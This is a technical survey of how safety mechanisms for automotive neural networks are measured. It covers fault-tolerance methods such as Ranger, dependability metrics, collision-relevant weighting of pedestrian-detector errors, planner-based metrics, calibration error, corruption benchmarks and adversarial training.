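Range restriction is the best-known mechanism for protecting neural networks against bit flips. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) introduced a version called Ranger in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They ran about 20% of the training images through a network and recorded the largest value that each activation layer produced. When the network is in use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that maximum, both in the activation layer and in certain layers that follow it. A flipped bit then causes a small error instead of a very large one, and networks usually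 tolerate small errors.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For each network, they chose ten inputs that it handled correctly without faults, then injected thousands of single-bit faults into the results of its calculations. Across the classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44%. For the steering networks, they counted deviations above 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees and averaged the four rates. This average fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in Comma.ai's network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in Nvidia's Dave.

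The paper's headline result for steering is a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, but those two results average 22.70% before and 3.92% after. The starting value does match if the original Dave is replaced with a later version that Chen and colleagues had retrained to output degrees instead of radians. So the headline figures seem to include a network that had also been improved in another way.

These percentages are shares of injected faults, not failure rates. If a processor had 100 such flips per billion hours, the classifier would produce about 15 corrupted outputs per billion hours without Ranger and 0.4 with it. The results can be compared with a limit such as 10 FIT only after this conversion, and the comparison still assumes that every corrupted output is dangerous.

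Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined three classifiers and also flipped bits in the stored weights, which Chen and colleagues had assumed were protected by error-correcting memory. Checking for values outside the recorded range could detect about 99% or more of the silent corruptions from single faults. Repairing the damage was harder, and Ranger protected against weight faults much less well than methods that reset most out-of-range values to zero or a small number. Those methods cut the corruption rate to about 1% or less, by a factor of more than 50 for weight faults and 38 for faults in intermediate results.

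Chen and colleagues had rejected resetting to zero because it made VGG16, one of their classifiers, wrong on three of five inputs. Five inputs are very few, and the two groups used different number formats and faults, so the later, larger experiment by Geissler and colleagues deserves more weight but doesn't quite refute the earlier one. Geissler and colleagues also show how much a baseline depends on which faults the tester chooses. For their main comparison, they flipped only the sign and exponent bits, which made corruption about four times as frequent as flipping any of the 32 bits.

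Later work has narrowed the conditions under which range restriction helps:

- *Global Clipper* (2024) reports that existing versions fall short on object detectors built from transformers, a newer network design, and proposes additional clipping layers for them.
- *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested Ranger on six networks that calculate in 8-bit integers, and it made no difference to the attack's success in any of them. Each layer in such a network already limits its output to the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's bounds were simply the ends of that range.

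Chen and colleagues had expected Ranger to remain effective in 8-bit networks but had not tested any. The 2026 result does not measure protection against random faults, because an attacker chose which bits to flip. But the explanation for it, that a limit the network already has adds no protection, also applies to random faults.

Other mechanisms do not change the activations. *RangeGuard* (2026) protects the memory, and it kept a small language model working when one bit in every million was flipped. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, added a small supervising network that checks the class scores for suspicious relations. They report over 90% accuracy in detecting errors from single faults in the weights, across five combinations of network and dataset.

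### Where it fails: errors the network has learned

Engineers have wondered whether they could treat a network's mistakes in the same way. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports that participants in workshops with the automotive industry asked whether a misclassification might count as a "hardware failure" and whether the target values of ISO 26262 would then apply.

Ranger reduces the errors that bit flips cause, but not the errors a network makes without them. It removes about 97% of the corruptions that bit flips cause in classifiers. Without injected faults, however, VGG16 classified 64.72% of its validation images correctly whether or not it used Ranger. Chen and colleagues designed Ranger to limit the effects of faults, which it does by clipping unusually large activations. An image of a road worker in reflective strips produces activations of ordinary size, so Ranger has nothing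 to clip even if the network misclassifies the image.

A learned error is systematic. If the detector misses the road worker in an image, it will miss him every time it is given that image, whereas a bit flip is gone once the correct value is back in memory. The detector's hourly failure rate is not a property of the detector alone, because it depends on how often people like him step into the road, which varies with the city, the season and what workers there wear.

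The 32 million weight faults form a complete list, but no list exists of all the scenes in which a detector would miss a pedestrian. The total is therefore unknown, and "99% of errors covered" can only refer to the errors in a particular test set. A different test set gives a different percentage. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misses caused by rain and 10% of those caused by reflective strips. On a test set with 90 rain misses and 10 strip misses, it catches 81 + 1 = 82%. If the proportions are reversed, the same monitor on the same detector catches 9 + 9 = 18%.

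Drivers meet pedestrians more or less at random, so misses occur at some rate per hour whatever their cause. The absolute rate therefore transfers better than the percentage. A carmaker can estimate harmful misses per hour from a representative sample of driving, provided it states the roads and conditions. The estimate applies only to that detector on those roads, and it goes out of date when either changes.

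The standard for ordinary software is also hard to apply to neural networks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that programmers can eliminate every error on inputs they know about, while a trained network will usually keep failing on some of its test images. The paper interprets ISO 26262 as treating each of those failures as serious and in need of careful assessment.

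### Metrics made for networks

Since the hardware metrics don't fit, some researchers have designed new ones. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes eight, covering four properties. Robustness is resistance to distortions and deliberate manipulation. Interpretability means people can understand what the network has learned. Completeness means the training data cover the important scenarios, and correctness means the network does its task without errors.

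| Metric | What it computes | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of operating conditions that occur in the dataset | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-activation | Share of all on/off combinations of k neurons in one layer that the dataset produces | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron activation pattern | Share of images from one scenario that switch on an unusual number of neurons | Robustness, completeness, interpretability |
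| Adversarial confidence loss | Average change in confidence under the most damaging of several image distortions | Robustness, correctness |
| Scenario-based degradation | Ordinary performance, split by scenario or reduced for missing scenarios | Completeness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | Share of the influential image positions that lie on the object | Interpretability, correctness |
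| Occlusion sensitivity | Share of the object's area where covering a small patch sharply lowers the score | Robustness, interpretability |
| Weighted confusion | Errors multiplied by penalties for their severity | Correctness |

Scenario coverage shows the reasoning behind the first two. Three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes form only 18 combinations, but 40 conditions with two options each would form about a trillion, more than anyone could photograph. Cheng and colleagues therefore count the pairs of conditions that appear in the images. The example has 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape, for a total of 21. An image of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curving tarmac road each cover three pairs, so the coverage is 6/21, or 29%. Adding an image of a cloudy, curving mud road raises it to 9/21.

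Data that covers every pair of conditions can still leave out a dangerous combination of three, such as an unlit road, rain and a pedestrian in dark clothes. The metric also describes only the data, not the network's accuracy, so it could be perfect even for a detector that misses every pedestrian.

For the heat-map metrics, a tester makes a heat map by covering patches of the image, then marks the positions where the score for the object drops below a chosen threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the tester marks nine positions, and five of them lie on the pedestrian, who takes up thirty positions. Interpretation precision is 5/9, which suggests that the network relies partly on the background. Occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, and the five positions are all on the head. This helps in deciding what to test, but 5/30 is not an estimate of how many pedestrians with hidden heads the detector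 will miss.

Adversarial confidence loss has a similar gap, because it doesn't measure whether an object is still detected. If a distortion lowers the confidence in "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, the loss for that image is 0.22, but the car is still detected at a threshold of 0.5. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 is a loss of only 0.04, but the car would no longer be detected. Of the eight metrics, only the weighted confusion metric accounts for the severity of an error, and how to choose its weights is a separate question.

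The original paper does not claim that better values on these metrics go with fewer harmful errors, and it describes a "complete and validated set" of metrics as still an ultimate goal. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) turned many of the metrics into a software toolkit. They report that Audi used a proprietary version on a component for automated highway driving, but they give no error counts from that work. In their demonstration on traffic signs, the network was robust to haze and fog but vulnerable to snow. In one image, random noise cut the confidence in the correct sign from 100% to 16.6%. These results are useful for diagnosing the network's sensitivity, but they do not measure accidents.

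*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the toolkit in use. One team was building a classifier for signs of diabetic eye disease, and another was building a detector for pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels. In the tunnel project, noise lowered the network's confidence by 95% on average. The developers trained new networks on noisy images and chose the one that best resisted camera noise, since snow and haze affect only the cameras near the tunnel entrances. In the medical project, a monitor found images that were unlike anything in the training data, although the network had classified them with at least 92% confidence.

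Sahu and colleagues conclude that the toolkit helped increase accuracy and robustness. It may have, but they did not compare the results with those of a parallel team working without it, or count harmful errors before and after. Their medical case also raises a doubt about neuron k-activation. Cheng and colleagues treat higher coverage as better because it means more varied test data. In the eye-disease network, however, coverage fell late in training, and the developers saw this as a good sign because they believed the network was dropping features it did not need. Since either a rise or a fall in coverage can be read as an improvement, developers need to explain what a change means before using it as evidence of safety.

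The safest choice of metric for a claim about a mechanism is a count of the error named in the claim, under the conditions stated there. For a monitor, the corresponding metric is the safety gain, which is the hazard the monitor removes. Coverage and heat maps help identify what to test.

### Making the comparison fair

The comparison should be between the same system with and without the mechanism, with nothing else changed. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of a network accelerator for satellites, comes close to this. It compares a hardened version of the accelerator with the original and injects 100,000 random faults in each scenario. A second change can easily go unnoticed, as in the average that seems to include a retrained Dave. If the mechanism is a training method, the comparison needs two trained networks with the same design, amount of data and tuning time.

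Both versions must also be tested on the same data, which neither should have seen during development. In fault injection, the faults must be the same too. The 2026 study of 8-bit networks, for example, repeated its attacks on the protected networks with identical bit flips. If it had used new flips, some of the difference in results could have been due to chance.

Lowering a detector's threshold finds more people but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the original detector misses 10% of pedestrians with one false alarm per 100 kilometres, and the modified one misses 8% with three. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have achieved the same result without the mechanism. Before looking at the test results, a team should use separate data to set each threshold so that both detectors have the same false-alarm rate. It can then compare their misses on the test set. A team that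 tries ten thresholds on the test set and reports the best one has fitted the mechanism to that test set.

Because both versions see the same pedestrians, the results come in pairs, and the pairs contain information that two percentages hide. Suppose that of 1,000 pedestrians the original detector misses 100 and the modified one 80:

| | Modified detector finds | Modified detector misses |
|---|---|---|
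| Original detector finds | 890 | 10 |
| Original detector misses | 30 | 70 |

The mechanism rescued 30 people and lost 10 whom the original had found. Someone should look at those 10, since they may have something in common, such as being children. The pairs also give a more precise answer. With b = 30 rescued, c = 10 lost and n = 1,000, an approximate 95% interval for the reduction in the miss rate is

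(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 2.0 ± 1.2 percentage points, or between 0.8 and 3.2. Treating the two results as if they came from different pedestrians gives 2.0 ± 2.5 points, an interval that includes no improvement at all.

The interval is reliable only if the 1,000 cases are independent. A hundred video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one case than to a hundred. The Ranger experiments have a related limitation, since they tested each network on only ten images. They injected many faults, so the 95% margins for the main results were at most about 1.5 percentage points. Those margins show how much the results might vary with other faults, but hardly reflect how much they might vary with other images. The number of cases needed depends on the claim being made.

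A mechanism's drawbacks belong in the same table as its benefits, measured on the same system. Ranger increased the number of calculations by 0.53% and the average running time by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Tighter limits have larger drawbacks. For the retrained Dave, Chen and colleagues tried setting the bound at the 99.9th percentile of the recorded values instead of the maximum. The share of injected faults that turned the steering by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. They call the loss of accuracy marginal. The average steering error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 41%. The loss of accuracy affects everyday driving without any fault, while the tighter bound helps only in the rare moments after a bit has flipped. Whether it makes the car safer overall depends on how often bits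 flip, which the injection experiment doesn't measure.

A metric that counts only silent errors also leaves out faults that make the network produce infinity or "not a number" instead of a wrong class. Geissler and colleagues counted these separately and assumed that they do not endanger anyone, because the car can repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback. With ten weight faults at once, such events occurred in 22% of runs of VGG-16 and 26% of runs of AlexNet, and range restriction did not reduce them. A mechanism that stopped the car at every error would score perfectly on silent errors, even though it would repeatedly stop the car in traffic.

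## Deciding which errors matter for safety

The usual metrics for pedestrian detectors give every missed pedestrian the same weight, whether or not the miss affects safety. These metrics include recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and average precision, which combines recall with the share of the detector's reports that are correct. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is very unlikely to affect emergency braking, yet it counts as much as missing someone directly in front of the car.

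### The people a car is about to reach

The car's stopping distance gives a rough idea of which pedestrians matter. For speed v, reaction time t_r and deceleration a, it is

d = v · t_r + v² / (2a)

At 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, a car that reacts within one second and brakes at 7 m/s² travels 8.3 metres before the brakes act and 5.0 metres while they do, which makes about 13 metres. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, 10 of them within that distance:

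| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed beyond 13 m | 10 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Missed within 13 m | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Recall for all pedestrians | 90% | 95% |
| Recall within 13 m | 100% | 50% |

An engineer who chose by overall recall would pick detector B, which finds only half of the people the car is about to reach. Willers and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, that harmless misses at a distance make a detector look less safe than it is. Overall recall understates detector A's safety in this way, but it overstates detector B's.

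Recall within 13 metres is the simplest example of a relevance zone, an area outside which errors don't count. The zone in the table is slightly too small. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 10 metres, the car has only 1.7 metres left to brake after its reaction time and hits the person at 24 km/h instead of 30. The detector has to find people before they come within 13 metres to prevent a collision, so the zone should extend some way beyond the stopping distance.

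A zone can also take account of how each road user moves. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a metric that dates from 2020. It predicts the positions of the car and of every real object over the time the car needs to brake to a halt, plus 10%. A miss is safety-critical if the distance between the two falls below a minimum from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. The metric then multiplies the detector's score by a factor for the worst likely injury: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. In an example based on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit, so the score is 0. (Volk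 and colleagues had raised the speeds in the scene to make a collision possible.)

Volk and colleagues tested three image detectors on KITTI and on three simulated roads. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a much better mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly worse safety score (0.46 against 0.48). On the simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, found only 14% of the objects but had a safety score of 0.79, which they label "very good". That scene contained two objects, one of them too far away to matter. The labels deserve little trust, because they set the injury factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into four levels and did not check the factors or the labels against accident data.

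### Weights instead of a boundary

A zone has a sharp edge, so a pedestrian just inside it counts fully and one just outside it not at all. Weights make the transition gradual:

weighted recall = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if the detector finds pedestrian i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that pedestrian's weight. A common basis for the weight is the time to collision, which is the distance R divided by the closing speed Δv. A car travelling at 30 km/h would reach a person standing 10 metres ahead in 1.2 seconds and one standing 500 metres ahead in 60 seconds. If the weight is one divided by this time, the nearer person counts 50 times as much.

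Other weightings give very different results. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) criticises a scheme by Deng and colleagues in which the weight falls with the cube of the distance. Under that scheme, the nearer person would count 125,000 times as much as the farther one, and an obstacle behind the car would count the same as one equally far ahead.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other schemes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's group rates objects by distance, time to collision and whether their path lines up with the car's. For pedestrian detection, Lyssenko and colleagues calculate time to collision from the positions road users could reach, which allows for changes in speed or direction.

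Kaul and colleagues themselves replace the abstract weight with a physical quantity, the braking that an error would demand. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · t_r))

Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for an automated car. At 30 km/h, stopping before a pedestrian 500 metres away requires a deceleration of 0.07 m/s², compared with 2.8 m/s² at 15 metres and 6.3 m/s² at 8 metres. They rate anything below 2 m/s² as safe and anything above 6 m/s² as an imminent danger. For a missed object, they record the highest deceleration required while the detector misses it. For a phantom object, they multiply the average deceleration by the duration, since a car that brakes gently for a long time also loses a lot of speed. One phantom vehicle stayed in a detector's output for 19 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 m/s²,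 but braking for it would have needlessly slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

They applied these metrics to three detection systems and two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. On nuScenes, a system called CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but caused a third less needless braking, because its phantoms did not last as long. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint caused more than twice as much needless braking as AB3DMOT.

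The number of critical errors also depended heavily on a preliminary filter that discards objects the car could not hit. A cautious filter, which keeps any object that could reach the car under moderate acceleration, left 2,946 critical misses on nuScenes. A stricter filter, which extrapolates a single path for each vehicle, left 47. The cautious filter uses no map, and about 90% of the critical misses involving other cars were outside the car's own path, many by more than 20 metres. The stricter filter can overlook a vehicle that is about to turn. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a system.

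### Misses in a row

The danger of missed detections also depends on how they are spread over time. Willers and colleagues point out that tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, can usually bridge a single missed frame, because people don't vanish within a few milliseconds. A miss over several consecutive frames is much more serious. Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 10 frames out of 40. Its recall per frame is 75% however the misses are distributed. The tracker can fill them in if they are scattered, but if they are consecutive, a car at 30 km/h may travel 4.2 metres without reacting to the pedestrian.

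A metric that separates the two cases is the share of encounters in which the longest run of missed frames, L, reaches some limit k:

M_k = (encounters with L ≥ k) / (all encounters)

The stopping distance helps in choosing k. If a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car has 6.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 16 frames. If the detector misses the first 17 frames, braking can no longer prevent the collision. A tracker cannot help because it has nothing to follow until the detector first finds the person.

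Volk and colleagues penalise such delays gradually. They start the clock when an object enters the safety-critical area, and count any delay longer than the average twice. The penalty factor is 1 for delays up to 0.1 seconds and falls linearly to 0 when the delay equals the time the car needs to brake to a halt. That time is 1.2 seconds in the 30 km/h example, so a delay of half a second reduces the score by more than a third. Abrecht and colleagues describe another approach, in which Lyssenko and colleagues built a test set from relevant encounters with pedestrians and measured how unstable the detections were over consecutive frames.

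### Errors that change the plan

None of these formulas includes the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the real objects as input and once with the detector's output, and compare the plans. Their metric is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | real objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) )

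In this formula, p is the probability the planner assigns to the car being at position x after Δ seconds, and the sum covers about four seconds in quarter-second steps. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a distribution P differs from another, Q, by adding up P · ln(P/Q) over all positions. Suppose the car has only two options at one time step. With a pedestrian in its input, the planner assigns 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. Without the pedestrian, it assigns 10% to stopping and 90% to driving on. The divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or 1.76. If missing a pedestrian 500 metres away changes neither probability, the divergence is 0.

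Philion and colleagues trained their planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore. They gave it no rule about which objects matter, but PKL penalised missing near and fast vehicles more than missing distant and slow ones. The nuScenes detection score hardly distinguished between these errors. The researchers also asked people recruited online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using cases where the two metrics disagreed. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. The survey is weak evidence about safety because it measures opinions, and some participants' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

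Li and Yang object that a changed path is not the same as a bad outcome. A car might make a wide but harmless detour around a phantom traffic cone, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. Their metric, TIP, therefore uses the planner's utility U, a number that rates the outcome of each action. If a* is the best action in the real scene, they calculate for every alternative a

Δξ = [U_detected(a*) − U_detected(a)] − [U_real(a*) − U_real(a)]

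and take the lowest value as the score. In one of their examples, hitting a cone costs 10 points and braking hard costs 5. The cone really stands at the roadside, so driving on is better than braking by 5 points. The detector places it in the lane, which makes driving on worse by 5 points. The score is −10.

They also used TIP to show why nearer misses are not always worse. Their example was a car driving at 14 m/s (50 km/h) whose planner limited braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, so it needed about 30 metres to stop. They deleted a stationary vehicle from the planner's input at different distances. TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even if the detector had found it. PKL and the cube-of-distance scheme rated the nearest miss as the worst. Taken literally, TIP's rating understates the harm of the nearer misses, because braking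 late still makes a collision less severe.

Ten drivers then judged 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP disagreed with another metric. They preferred TIP's ranking to PKL's in 61% of cases. Li and Yang work for QCraft, whose planner they used for most of the tests.

Both metrics measure how strongly an error disturbs the plan, not how much harm it does. Suppose the cone stands in the lane and the detector places it at the roadside. The car now hits the cone instead of braking needlessly, but the TIP score is still −10. With a person in place of the cone and a collision cost of 1,000, a phantom person and a missed person would both score −1,000. Swapping the real and detected scenes in the PKL example likewise leaves the result at 1.76. An engineer therefore has to record separately whether an error leads to a needless stop or a collision.

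### Failed tasks and harmful failures

*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) uses metrics that separate harmful failures from harmless ones. A test is a success if the network completes its task without causing harm, a task failure if it does not complete the task but causes no harm, and a harmful failure if it causes harm, even if it also completes the task. For an emergency brake, a needless stop on an empty road would be a task failure, but the same stop would be a harmful failure if another car hit the vehicle from behind.

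They then correct for the difference between test conditions and real operation. They divide all possible scenarios into regions and estimate the probability of harm as

U_H ≈ Σ_d p_d · (h_d / n_d)

where n_d is the number of tests in region d, h_d the number of those that ended in harm, and p_d the probability of that region in operation. The same formula gives the probabilities of success and of task failure, and the three add up to 1.

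O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 tests spread evenly over all conditions, the network succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. All the collisions happened with goals more than 38 inches away. If the robot only receives goals up to 30 inches away, the formula predicts no collisions. If it only receives goals between 30 and 50 inches away, which made up two fifths of the tests, the formula predicts collisions in 5.47% divided by 0.4, or 13.7%, of cases. O'Brien and colleagues ran new simulations for these two cases and two harder ones, and every prediction was within two percentage points of the result.

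Separating harmful failures from task failures also changes how good a mechanism looks. Adding a simple rule that capped the goal the network received at just under 38 inches made the robot wait for the obstacle to pass. The rule only halved the total failure rate, from 9.65% to 4.82%, but it cut harmful failures from 5.47% to 0.007%, or about seven in 100,000 tests. Task failures rose slightly.

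The method is harder to apply to camera-based perception on a street. It assumes that a few known numbers describe each scenario completely, that engineers know how often each region occurs in operation, and that every region contains at least one test. O'Brien and colleagues leave perception to future work because the same description, such as "a tree in the rain", fits many different images. The weighting also corrects for how often each region occurs, but not for the mix of cases within a region. If "pedestrian at night" is one region and the tests include few people in reflective strips, the estimate will be too optimistic for a road where many people wear them.

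A harmful failure can also mean anything from a bruise to a death. Since Abrecht and colleagues define risk as exposure times severity, a natural extension is to multiply each term of the sum by the average severity s_d of the harm in that region:

risk ≈ Σ_d p_d · (h_d / n_d) · s_d

### What the weights assume

Every zone and weight contains assumptions about the car. The stopping distance alone varies widely, still with one second's reaction:

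| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m/s² | 13 m |
| 30 km/h | 3.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 18 m |
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 28 m |
| 60 km/h | 7 m/s² | 37 m |

A mechanism that finds more people within 15 metres but misses some between 20 and 30 metres would look helpful at 30 km/h on a dry road and could be dangerous at 50 km/h. Planner-centred metrics require even more assumptions. Li and Yang warn that their scores apply only to the planner that produced them, and that engineers must test the planner thoroughly before using it to judge a detector. So an update to the planner can change which errors matter even if the detector stays the same. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a joint metric for objects and lanes because an error in lane detection can also change how critical an object is.

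These objections don't justify going back to plain recall, which also has weights. It counts a missed pedestrian 500 metres away as much as one in front of the car. It is better to choose the zone or weights before seeing the results, publish them, and repeat the comparison with other plausible speeds and braking rates. If a mechanism reduces relevant misses under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, any claim of improvement should include the conditions under which it holds. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a further check, which compares a metric with collisions in simulated driving.

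Counting only nearby people makes the recall estimate less precise. Detector B's recall of 50% within 13 metres is based on only ten people, so its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%. A test set needs many more people at relevant distances than a random selection of street images is likely to contain.

The report should also include the unweighted results, because an error that is irrelevant to one function may matter to another. In one of the scenes that scored best on PKL, the detector reported several people who weren't there, but this made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an autonomous taxi must detect people on the sidewalk accurately, and they offer PKL as an addition to the standard metrics rather than a replacement. If one detector serves both an emergency brake and a function that picks up passengers,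 each function needs its own weights.

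## Measuring mechanisms applied before deployment

Before a car goes on the road, engineers can correct its pedestrian detector's confidence scores, train the detector on altered images, prove that small changes to an image won't affect its output, or study which neurons and pixels it relies on. The most direct test of any of these mechanisms would be to count how many pedestrians the detector misses when the car is about to reach them, with and without the mechanism. Most published results use a separate metric for each mechanism, usually measured on image classifiers, and each of these metrics can improve without the detector becoming safer.

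### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Temperature scaling and similar corrections aim at this. The usual metric for them is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N predictions into bins B_m by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

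ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any single bin:

MCE = max_m |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a network makes 800 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, and makes 200 with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60% right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04, and the maximum calibration error is 0.05.

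Both numbers depend on the choice of bins. Suppose the 800 predictions consist of two groups of 400. In one group the confidence is 0.93 and 98% are correct, and in the other it is 0.97 and 82% are correct. With ten bins of equal width, both groups fall between 0.9 and 1, and the underconfidence of one partly cancels the overconfidence of the other. With twenty bins the groups separate, so the expected error doubles to 0.08 and the maximum error triples to 0.15. The problem also occurs in practice. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that with the 15 bins used in earlier work, most confidence scores from convolutional networks, a common design for images, fell into one or two bins. As a result, the metric understated the error for some networks and datasets.

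Using many narrow bins causes the opposite mistake. If a perfectly calibrated network makes only ten predictions at 0.9, chance produces an average gap of about 0.07. With 1,000 predictions, the gap shrinks to about 0.008. A team can therefore lower its calibration error by collecting more test images, without changing the network. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this defect among many others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the bias varies with the network's accuracy, so the ranking of networks can depend on the version of the metric. This matters most for mechanisms that change accuracy, such as retraining. Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), but a careful tester will still report results for several bin counts.

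Confidence scores can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. The network in the example is correct 84% of the time. If an engineer replaced every score with 0.84, the expected calibration error would fall from 0.04 to zero, but nobody could use the scores to pick out doubtful predictions. The Brier score would penalize this change. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It would rise from 0.122 to 0.134.

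A pedestrian detector's calibration error usually covers only the boxes that the detector reports. A pedestrian the detector misses completely has no box or confidence score, so the calculation leaves out the worst errors. Averaging can also hide errors that the calculation includes. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a wildly wrong prediction may hardly affect the result.

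Finally, a correction fitted under one set of conditions may fail under another. Suppose engineers chose the temperature using daytime street images. At night, the accuracy of the 800 confident predictions falls to 70% while their confidence stays at 0.95, so the expected calibration error rises from 0.04 to 0.20. Since networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images, a good daytime result is weak evidence that confidence will be accurate at night, and engineers need labelled night-time images to check it.

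### Augmentation and corrupted images

Besides adding rotated and cropped copies of the training images, developers who use data augmentation change the lighting and contrast, blur the images, or erase random patches so that the network learns to cope with partly hidden objects. To find out whether this makes a network less brittle, testers use a corruption benchmark, which consists of ordinary test images with added noise, blur, fog or snow at several strengths. If E_{c,s} is the error rate for corruption c at strength s, and there are C corruptions and S strengths, the mean corruption error is

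mCE = (1 / (C · S)) · Σ_c Σ_s E_{c,s}

Some benchmarks first divide each error rate by that of a reference network, so that the hardest corruptions don't dominate the average.

The average gives every corruption the same weight, however often a car encounters it. Suppose network A is wrong on 5% of clear images and 20% of corrupted ones, while the augmented network B is wrong on 10% and 18%. B has the lower corruption error, but if one in ten images on the road is corrupted, A is wrong on 6.5% of all images and B on 10.8%. B would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 71% of the images were corrupted. Comparing the networks therefore requires their error on clear images and an estimate of how common each condition is, as well as their corruption error.

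The benchmark also loses its value if developers train on the corruptions it contains. A network trained on thousands of images with artificial snow may do well on more artificial snow and still fail in sleet, or in real snow that sticks to the lens. Test corruptions should differ in kind from those used in training, and some test images should come from real bad weather. Even a perfect score would not show that the network handles images of people in reflective strips, because those images are not corrupted.

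### Attacks on a robustly trained network

Adversarial training uses the most harmful alterations it can find instead of random ones. For each training image xᵢ with right answer yᵢ, an algorithm searches for a small change δ that raises the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} [ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ) ]

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, a change people can barely see. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within this limit. An attack can fail to find a change that would cause an error, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

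This weakness misled researchers for years. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. Tiny changes then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search stalls. Measured robustness is high even though the harmful images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then use the resulting image against the defended network. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Defences that looked effective against standard attacks often failed once testers adapted the attacks in these ways.

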